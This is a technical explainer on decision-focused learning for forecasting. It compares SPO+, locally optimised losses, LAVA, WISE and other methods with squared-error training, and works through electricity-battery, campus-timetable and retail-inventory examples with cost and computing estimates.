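In India, training on cost did worse than a simple average of conventional forecasts. Mukherjee and Panda tested five cost-trained price forecasters for a battery that buys and sells electricity. Over 1,158 days, the best of the five had a regret of 290,000 rupees per megawatt of battery per year, compared with 243,000 for the average of three conventional forecasts. The difference is small, about 0.7% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge, but training on cost is also much more work.

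All five still did worse than the average after about 13 times as many training steps. On 53 later days, none beat the average or a plain regression, although most of the differences from the average were too uncertain to count as evidence.

The contrast with Milan makes sense because the Indian battery's profit is linear in the unknown prices, and those prices do not affect which schedules are possible. The best schedule therefore depends only on the expected prices, which are what a model trained on squared error already tries to predict. The best cost-trained model still had 9% less regret than the plain regression, but averaging the conventional forecasts reduced regret by 23%.

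In Milan, the unknown load determines whether the plan stays within the grid connection's limit, and a small underestimate can be very expensive. An accurate mean forecast is not enough there, so training on cost can help more, as can using a quantile or a safety margin.

### Why the method does not carry over to Monash

Training on cost could also help at Monash, where the bill depends on an unknown load and underestimates in busy slots are expensive, but it's harder to do. The campus timetable is chosen from a finite list, so a slightly different forecast usually leads to the same timetable, and a larger difference can make the cost jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so training can't use it to improve the forecaster.

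Cao and Xu had a milder version of this problem because they used yes-or-no variables for battery charging and discharging. For training, they let these variables take any value between 0 and 1 and added a small quadratic term that guarantees a single best solution. To make the actual decisions, they solved the original problem with yes-or-no variables.

This is less convincing for a timetable. A battery that is 40% on looks much like one running at partial power, but no real timetable can split a class between several start times. The forecaster would learn to suit timetables with split classes, but a real timetable may need accurate forecasts in different slots. Researchers have also developed loss functions that handle whole-number choices without differentiating the timetable itself.

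Computing time is another obstacle. Training the Milan networks could take up to 100 passes through the data. For 60 months of campus readings, that would mean solving 6,000 monthly timetables. At 15 minutes each, the limit in Limmer and Einecke's tests, this would take one computer about two months.

The method could work for the battery part of the task. If the timetable were already fixed and the batteries could run at partial power, planning the batteries would be a convex problem, even with the squared peak charge, and a forecaster could learn from the cost of the plan. But the peak charge depends directly on only the highest load of the month, so most slots would provide little information about it. The forecaster would also learn nothing about where to put the classes.

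## Loss functions built from a decision problem

The cost of a class timetable provides no useful gradient for training a forecaster. For such problems, researchers replace the true cost with a surrogate loss, which has a slope where the true cost is flat.

### Why the gradient is zero

In the first example of a buyer with two time slots, the true prices were $50 for slot 1 and $52 for slot 2. Forecast B predicted $52 and $51, so the buyer chose slot 2 and had a regret of $2. If the model lowers its forecast for slot 1 to $51.50, the buyer still chooses slot 2 and the regret doesn't change. If the forecast falls to $50.50, the buyer switches to slot 1 and the regret drops to zero.

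The gradient in the Milan study included a factor for how much the decision changes when the forecast changes. Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, point out that this factor is zero almost everywhere for whole-number problems and for linear programs with unknown costs. The gradient is then zero too, however bad the forecast is.

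Minimising regret without gradients is also hard. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that one special case is training a yes-or-no classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, which can be NP-hard. Ties are another problem, because if a model predicts a cost of zero for everything, every decision looks equally good. A loss that assumed the best of the tied decisions would give this useless forecast a perfect score, so Elmachtoub and Grigas assume the worst one.

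### SPO+

Elmachtoub and Grigas's surrogate is called SPO+, after the title of their paper. With ĉ as the forecast costs, c as the true costs and w as a decision, it is:

`SPO+ = max over all allowed w of (c·w − 2ĉ·w) + 2ĉ·w*(c) − c·w*(c)`

The product c·w is the sum of each unit cost times the quantity bought. As before, w*(c) is the best decision under the true costs.

For forecast B, the bracket is 50 − 2 × 52 = −54 if the buyer chooses slot 1, and 52 − 2 × 51 = −50 if the buyer chooses slot 2. The maximum is −50. The best decision is slot 1, so the other two terms are 2 × 52 = 104 and −50, and the loss is 4. The table keeps the forecast for slot 2 at $51 and varies the other one:

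| Forecast for slot 1 | Slot bought | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $53.00 | 2 | $2 | 6 |
| $52.00 | 2 | $2 | 4 |
| $51.50 | 2 | $2 | 3 |
| $50.50 | 1 | $0 | 1 |
| $50.00 | 1 | $0 | 0 |
| $49.00 | 1 | $0 | 0 |

While the decision is wrong, the loss falls by $2 for every $1 reduction in the forecast for slot 1. The loss is still positive at a forecast of $50.50, which only just gives the right decision, and reaches zero once the predicted gap between the slots is at least half the true gap.

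The loss is never lower than the regret. To see why, put the decision the buyer actually makes, w*(ĉ), into the bracket instead of the maximum. The formula then gives:

`regret + 2 · (ĉ·w*(c) − ĉ·w*(ĉ))`

The second part cannot be negative, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under the forecast. Taking the maximum can only raise the total.

SPO+ is also convex in the forecast, so for a linear forecasting model, training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The training program can use this as its gradient:

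`2 · (w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c))`

For forecast B, 2ĉ − c is $54 for slot 1 and $50 for slot 2, so the second term selects slot 2. The gradient is +2 for slot 1 and −2 for slot 2. Moving against the gradient by half its size lowers the slot 1 forecast to $51 and raises the slot 2 forecast to $52, so the buyer chooses slot 1. The program can find w*(c) once for each training example, but it must solve for w*(2ĉ − c) again whenever the forecast changes.

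Given unlimited data and a fully flexible model, SPO+ leads to the best decisions if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their mean, and one decision is clearly best under that mean. Electricity prices are often far from symmetric. In the earlier example, a slot costs $40 nine days in ten and $300 on the tenth, and the buyer could pay a fixed $50 instead. The mean is $66, so the buyer should take the fixed price, and a model trained on squared error would do so because it forecasts the mean. But the average SPO+ loss is 59.6 for a forecast of $66 and reaches its minimum of 26 at a forecast of $45. A model trained on SPO+ would therefore choose the uncertain slot, the same mistake as a model trained on absolute error.

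### Why the Monash peak charge does not fit

SPO+ requires a cost that is linear in the predicted quantities, and a set of allowed decisions that does not depend on them. An unknown price multiplied by the energy bought satisfies both conditions. At Monash, the unknown was the load, and the peak charge was:

`0.005 · (highest value of load + activities + batteries)²`

The square would not be a problem if the peak always fell in the same slot. With an unknown load L and a planned addition a in that slot, the square is L² + 2La + a². The first term is the same for every schedule, the second is linear in L, and the third is known in advance.

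The mean forecast can lead to the wrong schedule because the charge depends on the peak, and the load helps determine which slot sets the peak. If the charge were linear in the load, the mean forecast would give the right average charge, apart from an amount common to all schedules. In the earlier example with a class at 10:00 or 12:00, the mean forecast underestimated the charge by more for one slot than for the other, which led to the wrong choice.

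Rewriting the problem doesn't help much. Representing the peak with separate variables, as the winning team did, moves the load from the cost to the constraints, where SPO+ cannot handle it either. Predicting the total cost of each complete timetable would make the problem linear, but even a small instance has far too many timetables for that.

### Locally optimised decision losses

In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (2022), Shah, Wang and colleagues avoid the linear requirement by fitting a loss function to calculated costs. Their method needs only a solver that returns a decision and a way to calculate its cost.

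To build a locally optimised decision loss, a program adds random errors to the true values in a training example. If the true prices in slots 1 and 2 are $50 and $52, one sample might be $53 and $51. The optimiser then chooses slot 2, and the program records an extra cost of $2, the difference between the true prices. After many such samples, the program fits a simple function that estimates the extra cost from the errors. Each training example gets its own function, and the forecasting model trains on these functions without running the optimiser.

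The simplest version is a weighted squared error:

`loss = Σ weightᵢ · (forecastᵢ − truthᵢ)²`

A large weight on a value means that errors in it tend to change the decision. The quadratic version also includes products of errors in different values. For the buyer, it could learn (error₁ − error₂)², which is zero when both forecasts are $20 too high. Directed versions have separate weights for overestimates and underestimates. All of these functions are convex and lowest when the forecasts equal the true values.

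If none of the random errors exceeds 50 cents, none can close the $2 gap between the slots, so every recorded cost is zero and the fitted loss is flat. With much larger errors, the loss would be fitted to forecasts that the model never makes.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, a straight-line model has to pick the best of 50 resources whose value follows a curve. The second chooses two of five websites for an advertisement, and the third divides money among 50 stocks. A score of 0 matches random predictions and 1 is the best possible:

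| Training loss | Pick one of 50 | Advertising | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Decision cost, with a handmade surrogate where needed | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Fitted, weighted | −0.93 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Fitted, directed weighted | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Fitted, quadratic | −0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| Fitted, directed quadratic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

In the first problem, the line with the smallest squared error slopes the wrong way, so the model picks one of the worst resources. (The paper says the input runs from 0 to 1, but the least-squares line would then slope the right way. The published scores are consistent with a range of −1 to 1.) The directed losses fix this because overestimating the best resource does no harm, while underestimating it can make the model pick a worse one.

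In the advertising problem, the model predicts how likely each of ten users is to click on each website. Its errors for the ten users tend to go in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling. Only the quadratic losses penalise errors that combine in this way, and they did best.

The fitted losses gained almost nothing on the portfolio problem, which already has useful gradients. The first problem is an extreme case, built so that a straight line cannot fit the curve. The advertising result is more convincing, although the researchers scrambled real click rates to make the model's inputs.

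A fitted loss can also look accurate but train a poor model. In the advertising test, all the fitted losses matched the recorded costs about equally well around the true values. The scores depended on how well each loss matched the true cost of the trained model's forecasts, which nobody can measure before training the model.

### Counting the solver calls

With N training examples and K samples for each, the method needs K × N solves. Ordinary cost training needs T × N, where T is the number of passes through the data. Shah and colleagues used 5,000 samples and 500 training steps, so their method needed ten times as many solves to train one model.

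These can all run at once, though, because no sample depends on another. With more than 20 processor cores, training took less time than with the handmade surrogate. The fitted losses can also train any number of forecasting models for the same decision problem, and after ten models both methods have needed the same number of solves. Fewer than 5,000 samples may be enough. In the advertising test, the quadratic loss scored 0.68 with 50 samples per example, 0.92 with 500 and 0.93 with 5,000.

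The method could be used with the Monash peak charge, but computing the timetables would take a long time. With 60 months of readings and 500 samples for each, the optimiser would have to produce 30,000 monthly timetables. At 15 minutes each, this would take one computer about ten months. A month has 2,880 time slots, so 500 samples could not determine a separate weight for each one. If the solver stops well short of the proven bound, as it did in Abolghasemi and Bean's experiment, much of the recorded variation in cost may come from the solver rather than the forecast errors.

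### Filtering the squared-error gradient

The methods of 2025 and 2026 mostly try to reduce the computation needed for training or make training more stable. Lee and colleagues start with the gradient of squared error and remove the part that the binding constraints cancel, such as the $20 error shared by both slots. For smooth problems, they prove that the remainder, after scaling for the curvature of the cost, equals the gradient of regret.

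A linear program has no curvature, so the method adds a small quadratic term to it during training. The gradient can still be very weak, and the training loss may then include some squared error again. For these problems the method is therefore a compromise between regret and squared error.

They tested it on finding the shortest path through a small grid and on choosing which of 100 items to pack into a knapsack of limited capacity. The forecasting model was linear, but the true costs followed a polynomial. A higher degree makes the linear model a worse fit. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible result:

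| Training method | Shortest path, degree 2 | Shortest path, degree 8 | Knapsack, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14% | 15.43% | 2.29% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 4.40% | 0.76% |
| Filtered error | 0.10% | 4.25% | 0.44% |

On the shortest path problem, the difference between SPO+ and filtered error is much smaller than the variation between runs. The difference is clearer on the knapsack problem, but SPO+ reached the ten-minute time limit and might have improved with longer training. The result on real stock data was weaker, with regret falling from 90.8% to 85.4% and a spread of about 7 points over five runs.

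### Letting prediction error guide the training

The Milan researchers trained on squared error first and then switched to cost. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) use both losses throughout training in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*. They found that the two gradients often point in conflicting directions, and that the squared-error gradient is typically 10 to 1,000 times larger. Adding them can therefore produce a step that raises the decision cost.

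The method scales the gradients of squared error and decision cost to the same length and moves in the direction halfway between them, so a step never conflicts with either gradient. In a second version, the weight on squared error fades after about 50 passes through the data, and the steps then depend mainly on decision cost.

They tested it on knapsack, advertising and portfolio problems, with regret scaled so that 0 is the best result and 1 the worst:

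| Training method | Knapsack, equal weights | Knapsack, different weights | Advertising | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.258 | 0.360 | 0.425 | 0.515 |
| Decision cost | 0.190 | 0.330 | 0.163 | 0.517 |
| Halfway direction | 0.066 | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.504 |

Much of the gain on the knapsack problems comes from using both losses, rather than from how the new method combines them. When the items had equal weights, a fixed mixture with only 1% of its weight on decision cost had a regret of 0.063, slightly better than the new method. In the advertising problem, every fixed mixture did worse than decision cost alone, so the more careful combination helped there. The method still has to solve and differentiate the decision problem at every step.

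### Probing for cheaper decisions

*PolyStepOR* (2026) does not use gradients. It makes many slightly altered copies of the forecasting model, solves the decision problem with each copy's forecasts, and moves the model towards the copies with the lowest true costs. With forecast B, a copy can lead to the cheaper slot being chosen only if it changes the predicted price gap by more than $1. If all the changes are smaller, every copy has the same true cost, so the method cannot determine which way to move the model.

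This requires many more solves than SPO+. If the program tries 100 of the model's parameters a little higher and a little lower, one at a time, each step tests 200 copies of the model. With 32 training examples per step, that is 6,400 solves, compared with 32 for SPO+.

The advantage is that the program needs only the true cost of each decision, not the best decision, which can take a lot of computation to find. In one test problem, which involved dividing a city into delivery districts, solving a single 60-unit example exactly could take about 400 days of processor time. *PolyStepOR* had an average cost of 554.0 on 35 test cases, compared with 557.7 for a model trained on optimal districts, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

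On a benchmark portfolio problem, its regret was 39% lower than SPO+'s. It did about as well as the best existing methods on knapsack and scheduling problems but worse on shortest paths, where nine of the ten hardest runs reached their step limit.

The method also works when the unknown quantity is in the constraints, as the load was in Milan. When the capacity of the knapsack was unknown and overfilling it carried the highest of three penalties, the method's relative regret was 0.48, against 2.52 for squared error. As in Milan, the squared-error forecast had no safety margin, so a fixed margin might have produced part of this gain. In a problem about buying ore for brass, *PolyStepOR* had only slightly lower regret than squared error on the purchases that met the metal requirements, 0.154 against 0.169, and slightly more of its purchases fell short.

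### Training without a solver

Berden and colleagues use the fact that a decision in a linear program is optimal if none of its neighbours is cheaper. The allowed decisions form a many-sided shape, and the neighbours are the corners joined to the best corner by an edge. Their program finds these once, before training. The loss, called LAVA, is then:

`LAVA = Σ over neighbours of max(ĉ·best decision − ĉ·neighbour, −0.1)`

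For the buyer, slot 2 is the only neighbour of slot 1. Forecast B predicts that slot 1 costs $1 more than slot 2, so its loss is 1. Forecast A has the minimum loss, −0.1, and predicting an even wider gap would not lower it.

LAVA uses only the decision that was best under the true costs, not the costs themselves. This helps when a company has a record of good decisions but not of costs. But for the same forecast, the loss is the same whether choosing slot 2 would cost $2 or $200 more. Finding the neighbours can also become impractical if many constraints meet at the same corner.

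In Lee and colleagues' degree-8 tests, LAVA had a regret of 6.19% on the shortest path and 1.35% on the knapsack, higher than SPO+ on both. On the shortest path, LAVA and SPO+ each took around 44 seconds. Training for all the methods stopped according to their regret on separate validation data, and calculating that regret still required a solver.

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, don't need even the best past decisions. They start from two properties of linear costs: doubling every forecast cost leaves the decision unchanged, and doubling every true cost doubles the regret. Their loss, WISE, therefore compares only the proportions of the true costs with the forecast, and gives more weight to examples with high costs. With ‖c‖ as the square root of the sum of the squared costs, it is:

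`WISE = ‖c‖ · ‖ĉ − c ÷ ‖c‖‖²`

The best forecast under this loss is the conditional mean, up to a scaling factor. For the slot that occasionally costs $300, a model trained on WISE would therefore choose the fixed price, unlike one trained on SPO+.

On the shortest-path problem, WISE was 4 to 100 times faster than the decision-focused methods Wan and Liu compared it with. It had lower regret when the linear model was nearly right and was competitive when the model was badly wrong. It also did well on a knapsack problem with two capacity limits, especially with only 100 to 400 training examples, and had a small advantage on a portfolio problem.

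But WISE does not account for the constraints, so the buyer and a battery owner would get the same price model. It still penalises a $20 error shared by both slots. It is closer to a well-chosen version of squared error than to a loss for one particular decision.

The table compares the number of solves each method needs in an example with 1,000 training cases, 100 passes through the data, 500 samples per case and 200 altered copies of the model. The counts exclude solves for validation.

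| Method | Solves before training | Solves during training | Total in the example | Costs it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the decision |
| SPO+ | N | T × N | 101,000 | Linear in the unknown |
| Locally optimised loss | K × N | 0 | 500,000 | Any |
| Filtered error | 0 | T × N | 100,000 | Linear in the unknown |
| Halfway direction | 0 | T × N | 100,000 | Any with a usable gradient |
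| *PolyStepOR* | 0 | copies × T × N | 20 million | Any |
| LAVA | N | 0 | 1,000 | Linear in the unknown |
| WISE | 0 | 0 | 0 | Linear in the unknown |

### The case for ordinary training

Squared error is enough when the cost is linear and the model has the right form, and it may need less data. Wan and Liu cite a result by Hu, Kallus and Mao that squared error has a faster learning rate in this case. If the buyer's forecast already puts a day's slots in the right order, the regret is zero and that day has no effect on a model trained on regret, but training on squared error still uses the day to improve the forecast.

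The experiments support this. At degree 2, where the linear model was nearly right, switching from squared error to the best decision-focused method lowered regret on the shortest-path problem by only 0.03 percentage points. In Jeon and colleagues' portfolio problem, squared error and decision cost performed about equally well.

Ordinary forecasts are also easier to reuse. After training their models, Lee and colleagues swapped the start and destination in the shortest-path problem. The existing decision-focused methods got much worse, while models trained on squared error were the most robust. Training for one journey does little to improve a model's predictions for roads that the journey never uses. Squared error was also the most robust when they allowed short selling in the portfolio problem, although it did worse when they reduced the knapsack's capacity. At Monash, where the activities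 differed between October and November, a forecaster trained on one month's timetable could have had the same problem with the next.

The claim that ordinary training is more stable has less support. In Jeon and colleagues' knapsack tests, results varied between runs as much for squared error as for decision cost. Squared error was stable when Shah and colleagues fitted a line to a curve, but it scored −0.95 every time.

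### The reply

Few real models have exactly the right form, and the gains grow as the model's form gets further from the true one. At degree 8, SPO+ and filtered error cut regret on the shortest path by more than two-thirds. The gain was smaller when the costs also contained unpredictable noise. With random variation of up to 50%, regret was 20.7% for squared error and about 10.4% for filtered error.

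An organisation could use a more flexible model instead of a different loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas compared the two approaches on a shortest-path problem, and a linear model trained on SPO+ led to better decisions than a random forest, even when the true relationship was highly nonlinear. Their data were synthetic, however, and averaging conventional forecasts worked better on the real Indian electricity prices.

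A stronger reply is that squared error loses its guarantee when the cost is not linear, as at Monash. But SPO+, LAVA and WISE all need linear costs, so they can be used mainly where a good ordinary forecast would be enough. Of the methods in the table, only locally optimised losses and *PolyStepOR* could handle the Monash timetable and its peak charge directly, and they require solving the optimisation problem the most times.

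## The cost of one loss function per business scenario

Training a forecaster on the cost of the Monash timetable would take a lot of solver time, as well as staff time. Before training, someone has to find out what forecast errors cost the business and write the decision problem in a form that a training program can use. Afterwards, someone has to check that the new forecasts lower the bill, and repeat much of the work when a tariff, a battery or a scheduling rule changes.

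### Finding out what errors cost

The Monash organisers gave every team the cost formula. A shop rarely has such a formula when it orders stock. It can estimate the cost of ordering too much from storage, interest and spoilage. If it orders too little, it loses the profit on the missed sales, but some customers buy a similar product instead and others never come back, and the accounts don't show either effect.

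In *Incorporating downstream, task-specific information in forecasting models* (2023), Kazmi and Paskevich warn that businesses often define such costs vaguely or observe them poorly. For their retail example, they had to assume that each 1% discount raises sales by 3%. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026) notes that a revised forecast can force a company to change supply plans it has already made, and that the resulting costs are also generally difficult to quantify.

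Sales records can also hide demand. In the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, contestants ordered stock for 599 combinations of shop and product. The product was out of stock in about 10.6% of the weekly records, so recorded sales were zero. The winning entry, described in *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026), treated those weeks as missing, because a model trained on them would learn to forecast too little. Training on decision cost would not fix this, because if 20 customers wanted a product that had run out, the records would show no demand and the calculated cost would include no missed sales.

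A general-purpose measure is a risky substitute for the real costs. In *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management*, Zhou, Arık and Wang (2023) tried one that compares surplus stock, shortages and swings in order size with those of a naive forecast. In one test on grocery sales, a neural network trained on this measure led to almost ten times the costs of the same network trained on squared error. Results with a simpler model were mixed.

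### Making the decision trainable

Some decisions are much easier than others to put inside a training program. Zhou and colleagues studied a shop that regularly tops up its stock to cover the demand it expects before the next delivery arrives. Its stock today depends on all its earlier orders, and training through such a long chain of steps is slow and unstable. They showed that the chain reduces to a short formula. Without safety stock, it is:

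`stock = forecast demand over the delivery time − actual demand over the delivery time`

If delivery takes a week, the forecast for that week is 70 units and customers want 80, the shop ends up 10 units short. If they want 60, it has 10 left over. The total cost is then:

`holding cost × average surplus + shortage cost × average shortage + order cost × variance of orders`

The first two terms are the pinball score from the 2024 energy contest, multiplied by a constant, so a forecaster can train on them with ordinary quantile regression, without a simulator or solver. Only the third term, which penalises large swings in orders, requires more than quantile regression.

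The Monash timetable has no such formula. Abolghasemi and Bean considered training a forecaster through the optimiser, but decided that the problem was too complex and that the training would take too much computation.

### Computing time for the Monash timetable

FRESNO's shortcut, which capped the peak load, solved a small instance in about 875 seconds on an eight-core computer. Suppose a team trains a forecaster on 1,000 examples, passes through them 100 times and solves one timetable per example in each pass:

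`1,000 × 100 × 875 seconds = 87.5 million seconds, or about 2.8 years`

FRESNO took about 1,800 seconds to solve each large instance, which would raise the total training time to 5.7 years. Both figures are for a simplified problem, because FRESNO left out the one-off activities and removed the peak charge from the objective. If each schedule took the week that Abolghasemi and Bean allowed their solver, training would take more than 1,900 years.

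Parallel computing can cut training to about 10 days if the program updates the forecaster after every 100 examples, since 100 computers can then solve those timetables at the same time. More computers would help only if the groups were larger, because each group needs forecasts from the updated model.

The computing still takes about 24,300 machine-hours, which would cost about $9,700 at an assumed price of 40 cents an hour. The winning team's schedules cost about $32,800 per instance in November, so a 2% saving would be worth about $660 a month. At that rate, the saving would take about 15 months to cover the cost of the computing alone.

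The program could call the solver less often by storing the timetables it has already found and choosing the cheapest of them for a new forecast, which takes only arithmetic. If it called the solver for one forecast in 20, the 2.8 years would fall to about seven weeks. But the stored timetables may not include the one the solver would have chosen, so training becomes less exact.

A locally optimised loss with 500 samples per example would need 500,000 solves. These would take almost 14 years on one computer, or about five days on 1,000 computers running in parallel.

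Another option is to let the whole-number variables take fractional values during training, despite the problem of split classes. *Two-Stage Predict+Optimize for Mixed Integer Linear Programs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (2023) does this, and reports that ordinary training is still much faster but leads to worse decisions.

The 1,000 examples would also be hard to find. With only 60 months of readings, the team would have to combine each month with about 17 different lists of activities. The extra lists would give the forecaster more timetables but no new load patterns.

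### Testing and rebuilding

To test the forecaster, the team has to calculate the actual cost of its schedules in months that it did not use for training. Suppose the new forecaster saves $600 a month on average, but the monthly saving has a standard deviation of $1,500. The number of months needed before a 95% confidence interval would typically exclude zero is:

`(1.96 × 1,500 ÷ 600)² ≈ 24`

The campus may have changed its timetable or batteries by the end of a two-year wait. A retailer with thousands of products can collect evidence faster, although a heatwave or a holiday affects many products at once.

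Simulation can replace some of the waiting. According to Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, the shipping company Maersk simulates the repositioning of empty containers to estimate how much money its forecasts are worth. An organisation needs something like this whichever loss function it uses, so training on decisions does not add this work.

If the university's peak charge changed, a forecaster trained on the old charge would need retraining, and the optimiser would need the new charge. A new battery or grid connection would also require retraining. In the Milan study, the researchers trained separate forecasters for the 18 kW and 40 kW connections.

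If the list of classes changed every semester, the campus might have to retrain twice a year. At $9,700 each time, computing would cost about two and a half times what a 2% cut in the bill would save. Starting from the previous forecaster should reduce the computing cost, because retraining would probably need fewer passes through the data.

### One forecast for several departments

Many organisations use the same demand forecast for purchasing, deliveries, staffing and budgets. These departments can lose money from opposite errors.

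Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The purchasing department pays $1 for each unit left over and $4 extra for each unit it buys at short notice. The delivery department, which books van space in advance, loses $4 for each unit of unused space and pays $1 extra for each unit it sends by courier.

| Planning figures | Purchasing cost | Delivery cost | Total |
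|---|---|---|---|
| Both use 20 | $130.00 | $40.00 | $170 |
| Both use 50 | $62.50 | $62.50 | $125 |
| Both use 80 | $40.00 | $130.00 | $170 |
| Purchasing uses 80, delivery uses 20 | $40.00 | $40.00 | $80 |

No shared forecast can bring the total cost below $125. Training the forecast on purchasing costs alone would move it towards 80 and more than double the delivery department's costs compared with a forecast of 50.

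A forecast of the whole distribution of demand would serve both departments, because purchasing could use its 80% quantile and delivery its 20% quantile. The organisation would then maintain one forecast and two rules for choosing a quantile. A department that plans a whole week at once may also need to know how demand on different days is related, which separate quantiles for each day do not show.

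Zhou and colleagues trained models for 18 combinations of holding, shortage and order costs. One data set had 334 monthly series, each with its own model, so covering every combination took 6,012 versions of each model type. The models tended to forecast too little when surplus stock was expensive and too much when shortages were expensive.

*Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) shows the same conflict in a weighted combination of forecasts tuned only for cost. As the cost of a shortage rose from 4 to 19 times the cost of holding a unit, the stock held rose from 2.3 to 34.1 units and shortages fell from 7.5 to 5.4. The combination's accuracy score became slightly worse because the best forecast for one cost ratio was not the best for another.

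### Accuracy and stock costs in retail

The M5 forecasting competition of 2020 released several years of Walmart sales data, which researchers have since used to simulate stock ordering. The peer-reviewed study *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) produced quantile forecasts with popular methods, then calculated the holding, ordering and lost-sales costs under several versions of an order-up-to policy.

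They found that forecast accuracy matters more when holding stock costs at least about as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method may not be the best, especially for products that sell irregularly and when ordering and delivery take little time.

A smaller simulation gives figures that fit this pattern. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested seven models on one food department in California over 28 days. The shop ordered exactly the forecast amount each day. Each leftover unit cost 1, and the researchers varied the cost of a missed sale:

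| Model | RMSE | Daily cost, missed sale costs 2 | Missed sale costs 5 | Missed sale costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM neural network | 2.207 | 1.858 | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Convolutional neural network | 2.260 | 1.888 | 3.674 | 6.652 |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 7.028 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.296 | 1.933 | 3.854 | 7.054 |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 2.179 | 4.258 | 7.722 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.677 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 7.558 |
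| Previous day's sales | 2.909 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |

More accurate models generally had lower costs, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between RMSE and cost when a missed sale cost 5. The LSTM network had the lowest error, but the convolutional network became cheaper than the LSTM as missed sales became more expensive, because its orders tended to be slightly larger.

The LSTM network missed an average of 0.615 sales per product per day and had 0.627 units left over, while the convolutional network missed 0.595 and had 0.697 left over. Based on the published costs, the two networks cost the same when a missed sale costs 3.5 times as much as a leftover unit. The LSTM network is cheaper below that ratio, and the convolutional network is cheaper above it. A shop choosing between them therefore only needs to know which side of 3.5 its own ratio falls on. Even the wrong choice would add less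 than 2% to the cost if a missed sale costs 2, 5 or 10 times as much as a leftover unit.

Ordering a higher quantile of forecast demand could save much more than switching between the two networks. When a missed sale costs 10, the newsvendor rule is to order enough to meet demand about 91% of the time. The simulated shop ordered the point forecast instead, and missed sales made up about 90% of its costs with the convolutional network.

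The link between accuracy and cost can be weaker for spare parts, which often go long periods without demand. Using artificial demand data, *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) found that XGBoost and random forests were the most accurate, but that older methods designed for irregular demand could lead to substantially lower costs. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* found a more extreme case in the RAF data, where the method with the worst accuracy score had the lowest cost when a shortage cost 9 or 19 times as much as holding a unit.

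Some improvements in a forecast have no effect. If a supplier sells in packs of 12, raising a forecast from 27 units to a more accurate 30 still means ordering three packs. Foresight reports that Johann Robette found in simulations that much of the effort spent on improving forecasts was wasted. He and Alexandre Warembourg now suggest first identifying the series for which a better forecast is most likely to make money.

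### What training on stock costs gained

Zhou and colleagues compared training on squared error with training on stock costs, using 10,000 series of grocery sales. One of their models was a neural network. The other multiplied sales from a week earlier by a single number, which they refitted as new data arrived. The table gives total costs with a small penalty for swings in orders:

| Cost of surplus / shortage | Network, squared error | Network, stock costs | One-number model, squared error | One-number model, stock costs |
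|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 20.30 | 18.39 | 21.22 | 18.51 |
| 1 / 10 | 152.01 | 116.40 | 197.22 | 107.03 |
| 10 / 1 | 64.61 | 29.72 | 32.96 | 30.18 |

The largest savings were 54.0% for the network and 45.7% for the one-number model. As in Milan, however, the baseline had no safety margin. The researchers set safety stock to zero to avoid unstable interactions with the unit costs, so the forecasts trained on squared error did not account for whether a surplus or a shortage cost more.

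A quantile forecast might have achieved most of these savings. The published totals for the two order penalties imply that order swings made up only about 1% of the baseline's cost in the 54.0% case, and even less in the 45.7% case. Almost all the rest was the pinball score multiplied by a constant. Zhou and colleagues did not test an ordinary quantile forecast, so their results don't show whether simulating the stock system added anything.

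The one-number model's results are another reason to start with something simple. When trained on stock costs, it did about as well as the network in two of the three settings and better in the third. On the monthly data with equal costs for surplus and shortage, training the network on stock costs led to stock costs about 10% higher than training it on squared error. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the cost-based loss can be sensitive to tuning.

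### Cheaper responses

An organisation can bring decision costs into its planning without training a new forecaster through the optimiser:

| Response | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each series by its size | Series measured in the same units | Small series are expensive to get wrong |
| Forecast a quantile matched to the costs | The ratio of the costs of forecasting too high and too low | The cost depends on several time slots together, as with a monthly peak |
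| Correct a finished forecast | Past forecasts and the costs they led to | The forecast mistakes busy slots for quiet ones |
| Choose among models by decision cost | A way to calculate the cost, and enough test data | All the models make the same mistake |
| Retrain a general model on decision cost | A trainable decision problem and solver time | The costs or constraints change often |
| Give scenarios to the optimiser | Realistic scenarios and a larger optimisation problem | Every scenario misses the same spike |

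Weighting by size suits Monash, where a kilowatt costs the same in every building, but it can be a poor choice for a shop. In the VN2 data, average weekly sales ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 99 units, so the best-selling item would have as much weight as about 330 of the slowest. If the slow items are expensive, the weights should depend on profit instead.

For a shop that orders each product separately, a quantile of forecast demand is the obvious starting point. Szabłowski won VN2 with a general demand forecast and a separate ordering rule that balanced a cost of 1.0 for each missed sale against 0.2 for each unit left at the end of a week. For a single week, ordering up to the 83% quantile minimises the expected cost. Keeping the forecast and the rule separate also made it easier to see which needed improving.

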